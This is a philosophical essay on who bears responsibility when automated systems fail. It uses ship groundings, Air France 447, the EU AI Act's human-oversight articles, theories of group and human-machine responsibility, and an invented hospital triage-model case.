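On the *Manawanui*, the charge against each officer is based on that officer's job. Rules about command usually work this way, at sea and in the air.

Every flight has one pilot in command. US regulations make that pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". A captain who lets the co-pilot fly the approach therefore remains responsible for its speed, even if the co-pilot set the speed bugs.

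A merchant ship's master has a similar position. The international safety management code requires the shipping company to give the master overriding authority on safety, so that nobody ashore can insist on keeping to a schedule. The officer of the watch is responsible for the ship on the master's behalf, even when the master is on the bridge, until the master explicitly takes over.

Navies go furthest in holding the commander responsible. US Navy Regulations, which would have applied on the *Palau*, call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute". The officer can delegate tasks to the crew but remains responsible for the ship's safety.

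None of these rules depends on who had the relevant information. On the *Palau*, the commanding officer was responsible for the ship, even though the plotter usually had a better idea of its position and a bearing taker might have been the only person to see that a landmark was in the wrong place. On Air France 447, the captain was asleep or resting when the probes froze.

In an emergency, too, the person at the controls may not be the one formally in charge of the ship. After the *Manawanui* grounded, the commanding officer told another officer to take over the thruster controls. The New Zealand Defence Force's inquiry noted that the officer who did so never formally took charge of the ship from the officer of the watch, and did not criticise him for this.

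There are good practical reasons for assigning responsibility this way. A crew can't stop in the middle of an emergency to work out who knows most, and passengers can't be expected to find out beforehand. If responsibility fell on whoever had the information, an officer might prefer not to know about a problem, whereas a captain who is responsible either way has a reason to ask.

### Do command rules require understanding?

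On one reading, these rules presuppose that the person in charge understands the system. An airline captain needs a licence and a qualification for the type of aircraft, and the New Zealand Navy's manual required the *Manawanui*'s commanding officer to hold a platform endorsement. Holding the office is then evidence of that understanding, so there is no need to examine what the person knows in each case.

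That evidence can be weak. Even a valid certificate shows only what its holder understood when they earned it, and some officers serve without the right one. The commanding officer of the *Manawanui* had been in command since December 2022 without the endorsement, and the officer of the watch had an endorsement he was not eligible for.

A second reading is that a captain is responsible because of her office, even for what she did not understand. The words "whether manipulating the controls or not" suggest that ignorance is no excuse. This reading is plausible for accountability, the duty to explain what happened. It makes sense to require the commanding officer to account for the loss of a ship even if she did not know that the autopilot was on. The reading is much less plausible for culpability. If a mechanic had secretly wired the autopilot so that it could not be switched off, few people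 would blame the captain for leaving it on.

The third reading is that holding an office creates a duty to obtain understanding, and it fits the details of the rules best. US regulations require the pilot in command to become familiar, before each flight, with "all available information" about it. The pilot is therefore responsible for getting the information they lack, as well as for acting sensibly on what they already know.

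The charges over the *Manawanui* also support the third reading. The commanding officer is accused of not being on the bridge near the reef and of not making sure that there was a plan. If office alone made her culpable, it would be enough to show that the ship was lost under her command. Only the officer of the watch is accused of failing to realise that the autopilot was on.

A commander must make reasonable arrangements for the right people to get and use information, but doesn't need to hold all of it personally. Whether one person can really make such arrangements for a large AI system is both a philosophical and a practical question. The master of the *Royal Majesty* met part of this duty when he asked about the buoy. He could also have asked how the second officer knew, or required his officers to compare the GPS position with Loran-C.

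The third reading has a weakness too, because people can only seek information they know they lack. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had used the GPS receiver for years without trouble and had no particular reason to ask what it would do if it lost its signal. A duty to find out is only fair if training or experience gives people some idea of what to look for.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the system fails and so protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

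The argument is that as a machine takes over more of the work, its human operator gets less practice and has less idea of what the machine is doing. The operator has less control, but when something goes wrong, the public and the courts still look for a person in charge. They find the operator, who was nearest and whose last actions are on the recording.

Air France 447 was one of Elish's examples. The autopilot flew the aircraft until it no longer could, which left two co-pilots in control who had hardly ever flown by hand at that altitude. Much of the early coverage still focused on their mistakes.

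Another was the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The company had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the car and take over if necessary. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking away from the road, so there were grounds for blaming her. But a company that assigns someone to watch a car that almost always drives itself can expect that person's attention to wander.

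The three accidents give Elish's argument mixed support. The NTSB blamed the *Royal Majesty*'s watch officers, but in the same finding it also blamed their employer and the design of the bridge system. In the Air France case, the appeal court held the companies solely responsible, the opposite of what Elish's argument suggests. However, the pilots had died, so no court could have tried them. The fines were also small, and AFP described them as symbolic, though it expected the verdict to seriously damage both companies' reputations.

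The *Manawanui* looks most like a moral crumple zone. The inquiry found failures in training, staffing, risk management and the approval of ships for new tasks. Many of these lay with the wider Navy, but all three people charged were on the ship. The case differs from Elish's examples in that the inquiry found no evidence that the steering or the power had failed, and the autopilot kept the heading it had been given.

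The main reply to Elish is that command carries real authority. A pilot in command may break almost any flight rule to deal with an emergency, and a master may refuse to sail, so they are more than convenient targets for blame. The reply is strongest when the commander had time to use these powers. The commanding officer of the *Manawanui* reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship struck the reef, and it would be hard to fairly blame her for not solving the problem in that time. But the charges against her concern a longer period. The survey had begun at about 22:00 the night before, so she had most of a day to ask for a written plan, stay on the bridge near the reef, or call off the survey.

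Her authority had limits even then. She didn't choose how many trained people the Navy sent her, and headquarters had ordered the survey. Elish's objection stands if the people who made those decisions never have to answer for them, even if every charge against the three officers is justified.

The officer of the watch, who faces the most serious charge, probably had less freedom to act than the other officers. He had charge of the ship and could have switched off the autopilot at any moment. But the Navy had certified that he understood the ship, although he had not done the training that the Navy's own standards required.

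### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, require people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use, a role rather like that of a watch officer. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, decide who gets credit or help the police.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

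- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

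Suppose a bank buys an AI system to assess loan applications. The developer has to let a loan officer see when a score is unreliable and overrule it. The bank has to choose a loan officer who knows how to do this, and let them do it. If the bank requires the officer to approve 300 scores a day and reprimands them for each one they overrule, the officer has formal authority but can't realistically use it.

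Under the original text, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

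The Act would not have covered any of the three accidents, even if the autopilots had used AI. It excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws. But its oversight requirements are meant to prevent failures surprisingly similar to those on the two bridges and in the cockpit. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers did not understand the limitations of their GPS receiver and relied on it too much. The supervisor on the *Manawanui* had the authority to intervene but not the training.

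The rules on command give a captain both authority and responsibility, whereas the AI Act gives the overseer authority but places the legal duties and possible fines on the provider and the deployer. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This partly answers Elish, because the Act does not penalise the nearest human for a badly designed system. An employer could still dismiss that person, or a court could find them negligent under another law.

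The overseer's role also corresponds to only half of the tracing condition. Article 14 comes close to the technical requirement that somebody understand what the system can do. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to understand that other people may hold them morally responsible for what the system does, and the Act doesn't settle what the overseer is answerable for.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This will catch a careless mistake by one of them, but both can easily make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph on the same screen.

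Much will depend on whether anyone checks that overseers have the understanding the Act requires. The New Zealand Navy had a comparable rule in its navigation manual, and the *Manawanui*'s commanding officer served for 22 months without meeting it. After the ship sank, the Court of Inquiry recommended checking that officers in key posts on the Navy's other ships had their endorsements.

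## Can the system of people and machines be responsible as a whole?

The New Zealand Navy charged three officers over the *Manawanui*, and a French court convicted two companies over Air France 447. Neither considered charging the officers or pilots together with their autopilot, alarms and controls, as a single unit. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009) argued that such a unit can be morally responsible for what it does.

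### Hanson's argument

Hanson reasons roughly as follows:

1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out.
2. When an act requires devices as well as people, the people and the devices carry it out together.
3. The people and the devices are therefore responsible together.

Hanson's main example is a murder. One conspirator provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson assigns responsibility to the conspirators and the car as a unit, not to the car by itself. He accepts that only the conspirators knew what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for a killing that never happened, and this one could not have happened without the car. By the same reasoning, two rescuers and their rope are together responsible for getting a toddler out of a well.

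But the killing also required the victim to run into the street. Hanson leaves out things that are always present or make little difference, such as gravity or the make of the car, but this doesn't exclude the victim's running. If everything else an act requires is part of what carried it out, the victim shares responsibility for the murder. Hanson could reply that the victim was only acted upon, but he would then need another test of what counts as acting. The obvious test, doing something knowingly and by choice, also excludes the car.

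In an earlier paper, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), Hanson treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere answered in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008) that an object isn't responsible for an outcome just because the outcome could not have happened without it. In the later version of the argument, the object alone has no responsibility, but causal necessity still determines what belongs to the responsible whole.

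Hanson also argues from degrees of responsibility. A girl learns to ride a bicycle, then to drive a car, and eventually becomes a president who can order a nuclear attack. Hanson assumes that she is equally careful throughout, and so thinks that only the change in what she is combined with can explain why her responsibility grows. A simpler explanation is that she knows a car can do more harm than a bicycle, and a missile far more than either, so she has more reason to take care.

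Hanson's argument from learning machines is harder to dismiss. Eurotransplant's computers rank patients waiting for organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between member countries. Hanson says that if such a system learned from experience, people would eventually be unable to separate what the software contributed from what its programmers and users did, and could only hold the people and software responsible as a whole. He adds that we already treat individuals this way, since hardly anyone tries to divide responsibility for a person's act among genes, childhood, training and impulse.

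But a system isn't necessarily responsible as a whole just because responsibility can't be divided among its parts. An inquiry could instead conclude that it doesn't know who was at fault, or blame the people who deployed a system that nobody could examine. And we hold a person responsible because they can consider reasons, explain what they did and act differently next time, not only because their genes and upbringing are hard to separate.

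### Can anyone punish a driver and a car together?

Courts suspend the licences of reckless drivers, and parents take toys away from children who misuse them. Hanson suggests that these punishments target the relationship between driver and car, or child and toy, because they separate the two.

Suspending a driver's licence doesn't fit very well with the idea that a court punishes the combination of driver and car. The suspended driver may not drive any car, while anyone else with a licence may drive that car the same evening. If the court were punishing the combination, it would only have to keep that driver out of that car.

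Heersmink finds the suggestion valuable but objects that only the human suffers, because the car doesn't care whether anybody drives it. He concludes that only sentient beings can be punished or rewarded, and that only the person in control is responsible.

Hanson answers part of this by pointing out that a court decides whether someone is guilty before it considers the sentence, so the fact that something can't be punished doesn't show that it isn't responsible. The pilots of Air France 447 had died and could not be tried, but that didn't settle whether they had been at fault.

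Heersmink's other reasons are better. He says that artifacts have no intentions and do not respond to threats of punishment. He was writing about cars and navigation apps. An AI agent may well behave differently if its instructions mention a penalty, so some machines might now respond to threats. That would still fall well short of understanding that other people may hold them to account.

Heersmink agrees with Hanson that a person and a device can sometimes act as one agent. For example, a blind man who has used a cane for years no longer thinks about the cane, only about where he is going. Systems without central control are different because they don't carry out any one person's intentions. Heersmink's example is a scientific laboratory where many researchers work and no single person directs them.

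A ship's bridge falls somewhere in between. The captain decides where the ship is going, so there is a centre, but ten sailors and a chart table are not much like a blind person's cane, because the captain has to give the sailors orders, wait for their reports and sometimes doubt what they say. By Heersmink's criteria, the *Palau*'s crew and instruments probably don't form an agent, even though the captain is in charge.

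Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares the usual theory of agency, based on intentions, with one based on how living things maintain themselves, and argues that only the second can count groups and human-machine systems as autonomous agents. But this kind of agency isn't enough for responsibility, because a single living cell also maintains itself and nobody holds cells responsible.

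### Two faulty sights

Heersmink applies his view to a navigation team like the *Palau*'s. In one case, a sailor who hasn't calibrated his alidade, the sight for taking bearings, gives the navigator a wrong figure, and the ship hits a rock and sinks. (Heersmink has the sailor report a distance, although an alidade measures direction.) The sailor, navigator and captain may then share responsibility as navy policy specifies.

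In the other case the alidade malfunctions, and the same accident follows. Heersmink thinks it reasonable to hold none of the three responsible, because the accident was beyond human control. He doesn't hold the alidade responsible in either case.

He is right about the alidade, but he judges the people in the malfunction case too quickly, because a fault in an instrument may well be within human control. In the invented harbour with the lighthouse, water tower and chimney, suppose that one alidade reads 2° too high, and its user takes the bearings of the tower and the chimney. The three lines form a triangle with short sides of about 65 yards, and every part of it is about 140 yards or more from the ship. A busy plotter might accept a triangle of that size. But the crew might discover the error by checking the depth of the water or a radar position, or by asking both bearing takers to sight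 the same landmark ahead of the ship. If the crew skipped these checks, or a workshop had returned the alidade without testing it, somebody may be responsible.

Heersmink takes a stricter view of another faulty device. Apple's maps app, introduced in 2012, directed drivers in Alaska onto an airport taxiway. Apple removed the senior executive in charge of the software. Heersmink thinks this made sense, but also that the drivers should have been at least a little sceptical. By the same reasoning, the people who make, maintain and use a faulty alidade can be held responsible for it.

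His verdict holds only if reasonable checks would have missed the fault. *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* makes the same distinction. If a device loses its calibration in a way the user can't detect, he thinks the technology is to blame, but not if the user ought to have spotted the fault. Which faults people ought to spot depends partly on their job. The philosopher Mark Sprevak replied in the same exchange that scientists are not excused when a bug in Excel or a computer chip spoils their published results, because others expect them to have checked the results by an independent method.

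Navigators have just as much reason to check their equipment. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground after a cable came loose. This was clearly a malfunction, but the NTSB still listed the officers' overreliance on the equipment among the causes.

### Agency in people, morality in networks

Giere took a firmer position than Heersmink. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he argued that people are the only source of agency in a system such as the Hubble Space Telescope, and that we should not extend agency to the system as a whole. He didn't think the facts alone could settle the question. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), he explained that the issue is how best to understand such systems, and that we can see why they matter without attributing agency to the whole.

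This lets investigators sensibly follow the information through people and devices to explain what happened, then look only among the people for someone to hold responsible. The approach fits companies less well. Vaesen quotes Giere as calling the idea of a collective agent "definitely unhelpful", yet the French appeal court held Air France and Airbus themselves responsible, rather than individual employees.

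The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the opposite view. As Heersmink explains it, many interactions that are each morally neutral or negligible can together produce a morally significant result. Floridi judges actions by their effects on those who receive them, so for him morality can be a property of a whole network of people and software.

His example is a bank that gives £15 to charity when a customer opens a credit card account, £2.50 more if the customer uses the card within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. A customer who uses the card within six months and spends £2,000 in total raises £22.50, and 10,000 such customers raise £225,000. Harm can build up in the same way. Suppose fifty engineers each relax one safety test, and each change adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a dangerous fault. Each change looks trivial, but together they add a risk of almost 5 per cent.

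Floridi supports his view by comparing it with distributed knowledge, with the example of the car that is not in the garage. Heersmink objects that two people who combine what they know can learn something new, whereas the charity receives only the sum of the donations.

Contributing to a good or bad result is different from being responsible for it. A customer who picked the card for its interest rate has done some good without earning much credit, while the staff who designed the scheme may deserve a lot. Floridi's approach can identify networks that do harm even though everyone in them behaves acceptably. That is useful to know about an AI system, but it doesn't establish that the network itself should be held responsible for the harm.

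### Can a police department know what no officer knows?

An organised group is a better candidate for responsibility than a driver and a car. Heersmink, too, accepts that groups of people can share responsibility, for example if a team of engineers releases an air-control system it knows might be dangerous. Because culpability depends partly on knowledge, a group might be culpable when none of its members was, if it knew something that none of them knew.

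The philosopher Jennifer Lackey doubts that groups can know things in this way. In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall set out the two objections she raised in a 2020 book and try to answer them.

Lackey's first objection is that such knowledge wouldn't guide what the group does. She imagines a UN commission whose 47 members separately enter data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate among Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this to the *New York Times*, but no member is aware of the rise. If the members then had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would have no reason to vote yes, even though the commission supposedly knows about the rise.

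She also argues that counting available information as knowledge blurs the difference between knowing something and being in a position where one should have known it. Someone who has good reason to open an envelope, and doesn't, should have known what was inside but did not know. Her example of a group is the Chicago police:

- Officer A knows that Jimmy Smith, aged seven, is missing from the Rogers Park neighbourhood.
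- Officer B lives next door to Jimmy and saw him leave home that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt.
- Officer C saw a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a park in Edgewater, the next neighbourhood.

By the logicians' definition, the officers have distributed knowledge that the missing boy's age and T-shirt match those of the boy in the park. Anyone who put the three facts together would send a car to Edgewater. But it seems more accurate to say that the department should have known the boy was probably Jimmy than to say that it knew. Saying that it knew would imply that it knew where to look for a missing child and did nothing.

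Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey about this case. In their view, a group knows something only if it is organised to handle that kind of information and the arrangement is working. The department had no such arrangement, so it didn't know, and an auditor could fairly criticise it for that.

They then change the example so that every officer has to send reports to a central computer, which combines them, switches on a light and prints the result. The mayor happens to ask about Jimmy, and a clerk delivers the print-out without reading it. Hiller and Randall hold that the department knows where Jimmy probably is, although no officer does, and that it would be to blame for not acting. If the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, every officer would have had the same beliefs, but the department would not have known where Jimmy probably was. So what a group knows can depend on its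 machines as well as on its members' minds.

They reply to the objection about guiding action that groups use their knowledge in particular, prearranged ways. The UN commission could agree beforehand to vote for the funding if the birth rate is rising, and leave an intern to press the button. The result would then determine the vote even if nobody had seen it. They compare an ordinary vote to a question that catches a person off guard, because people often fail to use what they know when that happens.

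Hiller and Randall also cite the *Palau*, saying that no crew member knows the ship's location but the crew as a whole does. They argue that surveying the sailors about the ship's position would be useless, because that isn't how the crew uses its knowledge. This is a fair point, but the plotter normally knows the position, so the print-out that no officer has read is a much better example.

Even there, the verdict depends on what the department is blamed for. Suppose the light comes on at two o'clock and nobody collects the print-out until five. Hiller and Randall would say that for three hours the department knew where Jimmy probably was and failed to act. A sceptic would say that somebody should have read the print-out. Both would blame the department, but ignoring a known danger is usually worse than failing to find out about one. The sceptic's charge seems fairer, since nobody at the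 department decided to leave the boy where he was. The same question would arise if an AI company's monitoring software recorded a warning that no employee opened.

If the computer had broken down, blame would depend on whether someone should have tested it. Heersmink did not address this question when discussing the malfunctioning alidade, and we can ask it without deciding what the department knew.

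### Who gets the blame in a laboratory?

How people assign blame is some evidence about whether groups can be responsible. Wray (2018), in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?*, points to evidence that scientists are unwilling to take responsibility for what their collaborators do. When a member of a research team falsifies data, the others blame that person and not the team. Wray uses this to argue that one scientist's knowledge doesn't extend through another the way it might extend through a notebook or a telescope.

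Pritchard thinks Wray's observation is really a problem for the idea that a group itself can know things. If it quickly becomes clear which individual was at fault, the individual lines of responsibility probably existed all along. In his view, a scientist's thinking can come to include a close colleague's work, but the resulting knowledge still belongs to an individual. He grants in a footnote that people's intuitions about responsibility, which they mostly form by judging individuals, might mislead them about groups.

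Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, objects that Pritchard's view puts the blame on the wrong individual. A research assistant might work with the head of a laboratory for so long that the head no longer checks the results, and then start falsifying data. If the assistant's work has become part of the head's own thinking, the head's thinking has gone wrong and the head should take the blame, but in practice the assistant usually takes all of it.

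Pritchard replied that the head of the laboratory might deserve some of the blame, but not if the head was properly vigilant and still couldn't have detected the fraud. He compared this to a person whose memory fails because of an undiagnosed brain lesion. He and Sprevak nearly agreed in the end, though Sprevak still suspected that people are too easy on laboratory heads.

Fraud is a poor test of group responsibility, however, because one person commits it on purpose. Blaming that person doesn't show that a group can never be at fault. The organisational failures behind the loss of the *Manawanui* are a better test, since they could happen without bad intentions. Pritchard also suggests that science may be organised so that people can identify who was responsible. If so, Wray's observation may reflect how science works more than how groups work in general.

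In *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, Palermos gives a practical reason for assigning some responsibility to the group. In a large physics experiment, scientists who communicate well should catch an individual's mistake before it does damage. If the organisers blame only individuals, they might replace them all and leave the faulty communication unchanged. Pritchard answers that one can look for structural faults without supposing that the group is an agent. He is right, but someone still has to repair the structure, and often only the organisation has the money and authority to do it.

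### What would a responsible whole need?

These arguments, together with Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for individuals, suggest that to be responsible as a whole, a system would need to have aims it can revise, get relevant facts to the parts of it that make decisions, and be able to act on them. It would also need to be able to answer for what it did, and last long enough to make amends or change.

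| Requirement | Navigation crew with its instruments | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Aims it can revise | Hardly: the captain and the Navy set them | Yes, through its directors and managers |
| Facts reach those who decide | Usually, within minutes | Unevenly, and sometimes not at all |
| Power to act on reasons | Limited: it can reorganise a fix but not cancel the voyage | Yes: it can delay or withdraw a model |
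| Ability to answer for its acts | Only through its officers or the Navy | Yes, to courts, regulators and the public |
| Lasts long enough to make amends | No: the full team disperses in port | Yes, if it stays in business |

The crew and its instruments, taken as a unit, handle information well but fall short on almost every other requirement for responsibility. If the *Palau* had run aground, an inquiry could have questioned its officers and the Navy could have changed its training, but no one could have demanded anything further from the unit as a whole.

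An AI company meets most of the requirements. It can publish an account of an incident, pay compensation and change how it tests its models, so it makes sense to hold it accountable as a group agent. Its culpability is more doubtful. A company doesn't suffer when it pays a fine, although its owners and staff may. If Heersmink is right that only sentient beings can be punished, fining a company is a way of punishing people. Someone who thinks punishment is mainly meant to change behaviour will be less troubled by this, because companies change their procedures to avoid fines.

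The machines affect what a company can know and do, as the police computer shows, and they can also affect how responsible their users are. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue that AI tools built into a person's thinking can broaden their abilities as an agent, but can also undermine their autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. But a company that deleted a harmful model would still have to answer for what the model had done, which would make little sense if the two had been responsible only as a unit.

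Most AI systems in use also involve more than one company. In the Claude incidents of 2026, Anthropic could take responsibility for the missing safeguards and the third party for the misconfigured test environment, but the two had no shared management that could have assessed the combined risk or can now take responsibility for it.

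## Can understanding spread over many people make any of them responsible?

A company can answer for its AI system as a group agent, but someone the system has harmed may also want to know whether any particular person was responsible. That is hard to say if everyone involved understood only a part of the system. Hutchins's crews seem to offer a way out:

1. People can be responsible for what a system does only if they understand it.
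2. No individual fully understands a complex AI system.
3. Ships' crews show that a group can have a competence that none of its members has.
4. So the people who build and run an AI system can understand it as a group, and their shared understanding is enough to make them responsible for what it does.

Every step of this argument has a problem, though it is tempting because it would make people responsible for AI systems without anyone having to learn more.

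### What the argument gets wrong

Nobody fully understands an airliner, yet its captain can be responsible for a crash. People need only enough understanding for their job. As Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. So the claim that responsibility requires understanding is plausible only if "understanding" means understanding well enough. Even if nobody fully understands an AI system, someone may still understand it well enough to be responsible for it.

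Some kinds of responsibility may require neither fault nor foresight. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener considers a lorry driver who takes every reasonable care but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. Kiener argues that the parents may still ask the driver to answer for the death, because he caused it and anyone who drives has a duty to guard against such accidents. The driver might say only that he did his best and it wasn't enough. Kiener calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability.

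The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. But if the driver shrugged it off as bad luck and refused to speak to the parents, he would be treating them badly, which is hard to explain unless he owed them something. Kiener's case therefore supports moral accountability without understanding. It doesn't support blaming the driver, and Kiener doesn't claim that it does.

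Culpability depends on what people understood, but Zhu and colleagues note that an organisation can remain responsible for something it didn't understand if it had an obligation to find out.

The claim about crews is true, but people can be competent without understanding, as the four sailors who navigated by rote showed. Real crews catch errors largely because senior members have done the junior jobs, which is a reason to give individuals a wider understanding.

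The last step has a further problem. Even if a group did understand a system, a member who had never heard of a particular danger could not act on it.

These objections don't rule out the more modest idea that several people who each understand a part might together meet the need, provided they are connected in the right way.

### One person who understands, or several?

In their tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first mention understanding on the part of "one or more" people, which leaves room for it to be spread over several. But they then ask for at least one person who has both the technical and the moral understanding, which seems to rule this out.

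Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an autonomous weapon. Its programmers know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for how it is used, because they assume that military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups have all the understanding the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no individual has both kinds of understanding.

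This makes it fairly clear that they meant one person. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the programmers and commanders in the example have evidently not talked to each other. The example shows that scattered understanding isn't enough. If the programmers had briefed the commanders on what the weapon could not do, the gap would have closed, although the commanders would still know far less about how it worked than the programmers did.

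When discussing design, the same writers say that meeting the condition means ensuring that the people along the chain can do their tasks and are well aware of their responsibility. This is closer to a requirement on a whole team.

Later papers mostly focus on one person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls for at least one human, as does *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study that then examines only the driver. Focusing on one person makes sense for a car, which has one driver, but nobody in a hospital or an AI company has an equivalent role.

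Zhu and colleagues come closest to accepting that several people can share an understanding. They say that a group has collective understanding if its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing this as people leave and evidence changes. No individual has to understand everything, and the members don't have to agree.

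The two readings are closer than they look, because the 2018 wording includes anyone who "is in the position to understand" the system. Someone who knows which three colleagues to phone, and can do so before the launch, is in that position. The condition can't cover everyone who could in principle have found out, or it would exclude hardly anybody. A reasonable limit is that the person has reason to think there is something to ask, knows whom to ask, and can get an answer while it still matters.

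### A triage model and a blank age

In an invented case, a public hospital introduces an AI model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using their age, pulse, breathing rate and other readings. Three groups each know something important:

- The data team knows that the model never saw a patient under 16 in training. It has therefore added a rule that sends anyone under 16 straight to a nurse.
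- The interface team knows that if staff leave the age blank, the software fills in 30.
- The ward staff know that children sometimes arrive without records, for example when a neighbour brings them in.

A baby arrives without records, breathing 16 times a minute. Babies usually take at least 30 breaths a minute, so such a slow rate may mean the baby is close to exhaustion. The software enters the baby's age as 30, so the rule for under-16s doesn't apply. A rate of 16 is normal for a 30-year-old, and the model puts the baby near the back of the queue.

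Each group acted sensibly on what it knew. The interface team and the ward staff could have worked out together that the model would treat some children as 30-year-olds. But they might still have hoped the model would identify a baby from the other readings, and only the data team knew that it had not been trained on any babies. If the ward treats 20,000 patients a year, one in five is a child, and one child in 20 arrives without a recorded age, the model will score 200 children a year as adults.

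Who is responsible depends on what happened to the three facts before the launch. Two of the arrangements below include a coordinator, whose job is to know who understands each part of the system and whether anyone has checked the parts together.

| Before the launch | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts never meet | Probably none of the teams; perhaps the managers who gave nobody the job of combining them | The hospital, with each team explaining its part | The hospital's board | The managers, who failed to arrange a joint check |
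| A shared log combines the facts, but nobody reads it | Whoever had the job of reading it, or whoever set it up without a reader | The hospital, which can now explain the whole failure | The board, which must also explain the unread warning | Whoever ran the log |
| A coordinator reads the combined result | The coordinator, if she launches anyway; the director, if he overrules her | The hospital, with the coordinator able to explain the whole | The board | The coordinator, who fulfils it by trying to stop the launch |
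| A coordinator knows that nobody has checked, and launches | The coordinator, with anyone who knowingly pressed her to | The hospital and the coordinator | The board | The coordinator, who fails in it |

When no one puts the facts together, the teams have what logicians call distributed knowledge of the danger, but this doesn't help the baby or make any team member culpable. The parents are still owed an explanation, and several people may have to provide it together. The managers may be culpable if they launched a medical system without asking anyone to find out how its parts worked together.

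The unread log resembles the police computer's unread print-out in the missing-child case. Zhu and colleagues call a repository that contains an answer a resource, which becomes part of collective understanding only when it has usable connections to people. Even so, someone whose job was to read the log can hardly claim that the danger was too hard to discover, since finding out would have taken a minute.

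The coordinator who reads the result may not know how to train a model or program an interface. But she does know that the software will treat some babies as adults, and that their parents could rightly blame her if she ignored this. She therefore meets both parts of the tracing condition, even on the strict reading that requires one person to meet both. Here, the three teams' understanding helps make her responsible because it reached her and she could act on it. When no one had put the facts together, the same understanding only helped explain how the baby was harmed.

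If the coordinator tells the hospital's director and he orders the launch anyway, he now understands the danger too, and the blame shifts to him.

The coordinator who launches without a check is a harder case, because she doesn't know about the blank ages. As with the drunk driver, her culpability depends on what she knew when she made her choice. She knew that nobody had tested the parts together and that the patients would include very sick people. She understood the gaps in what she and her colleagues knew, and that can be enough to make her culpable.

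### What should each person have to know?

Zhu and colleagues hold a person accountable only if that person has the understanding appropriate to their assigned responsibility, access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. This standard is fair to specialists because it doesn't blame the data team for knowing little about the ward. But all three hospital teams could meet it and the baby could still come to harm. The standard protects patients only if someone is assigned responsibility for the connections between the teams.

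Under one of the design patterns that Zhu and colleagues propose, a group can't take over a system just by receiving its documents. It must first show that it can find the right experts, combine what they know, explain the system's limits and identify what remains unresolved. In the hospital, it might have been enough to ask what the model would do with a two-year-old whose record has no date of birth, because none of the three teams could have answered properly without the other two.

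The pattern is still a proposal, which Zhu and colleagues examined using hypothetical cases. The existing products they mention, such as customer service agents that hand a conversation over to a human, pass on a history or summary of the conversation. The documentation for these products describes no test of whether the human has understood it.

Van den Hoven thinks people who use a system, like the pilot with the collision avoidance system, have a duty to check it beforehand. A triage nurse ought to see the sickest patients first, so she should find out whether the model could put a very sick patient at the back of the queue. Designers have a matching duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

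In the triage case, the designers fall short. The screen shows a nurse the number 30 whether the patient is 30 or nobody entered an age. If it had read "30 (assumed)", a nurse holding a baby would have noticed the mistake at once. Blaming her for not checking would be unfair when the screen didn't show that the age was assumed.

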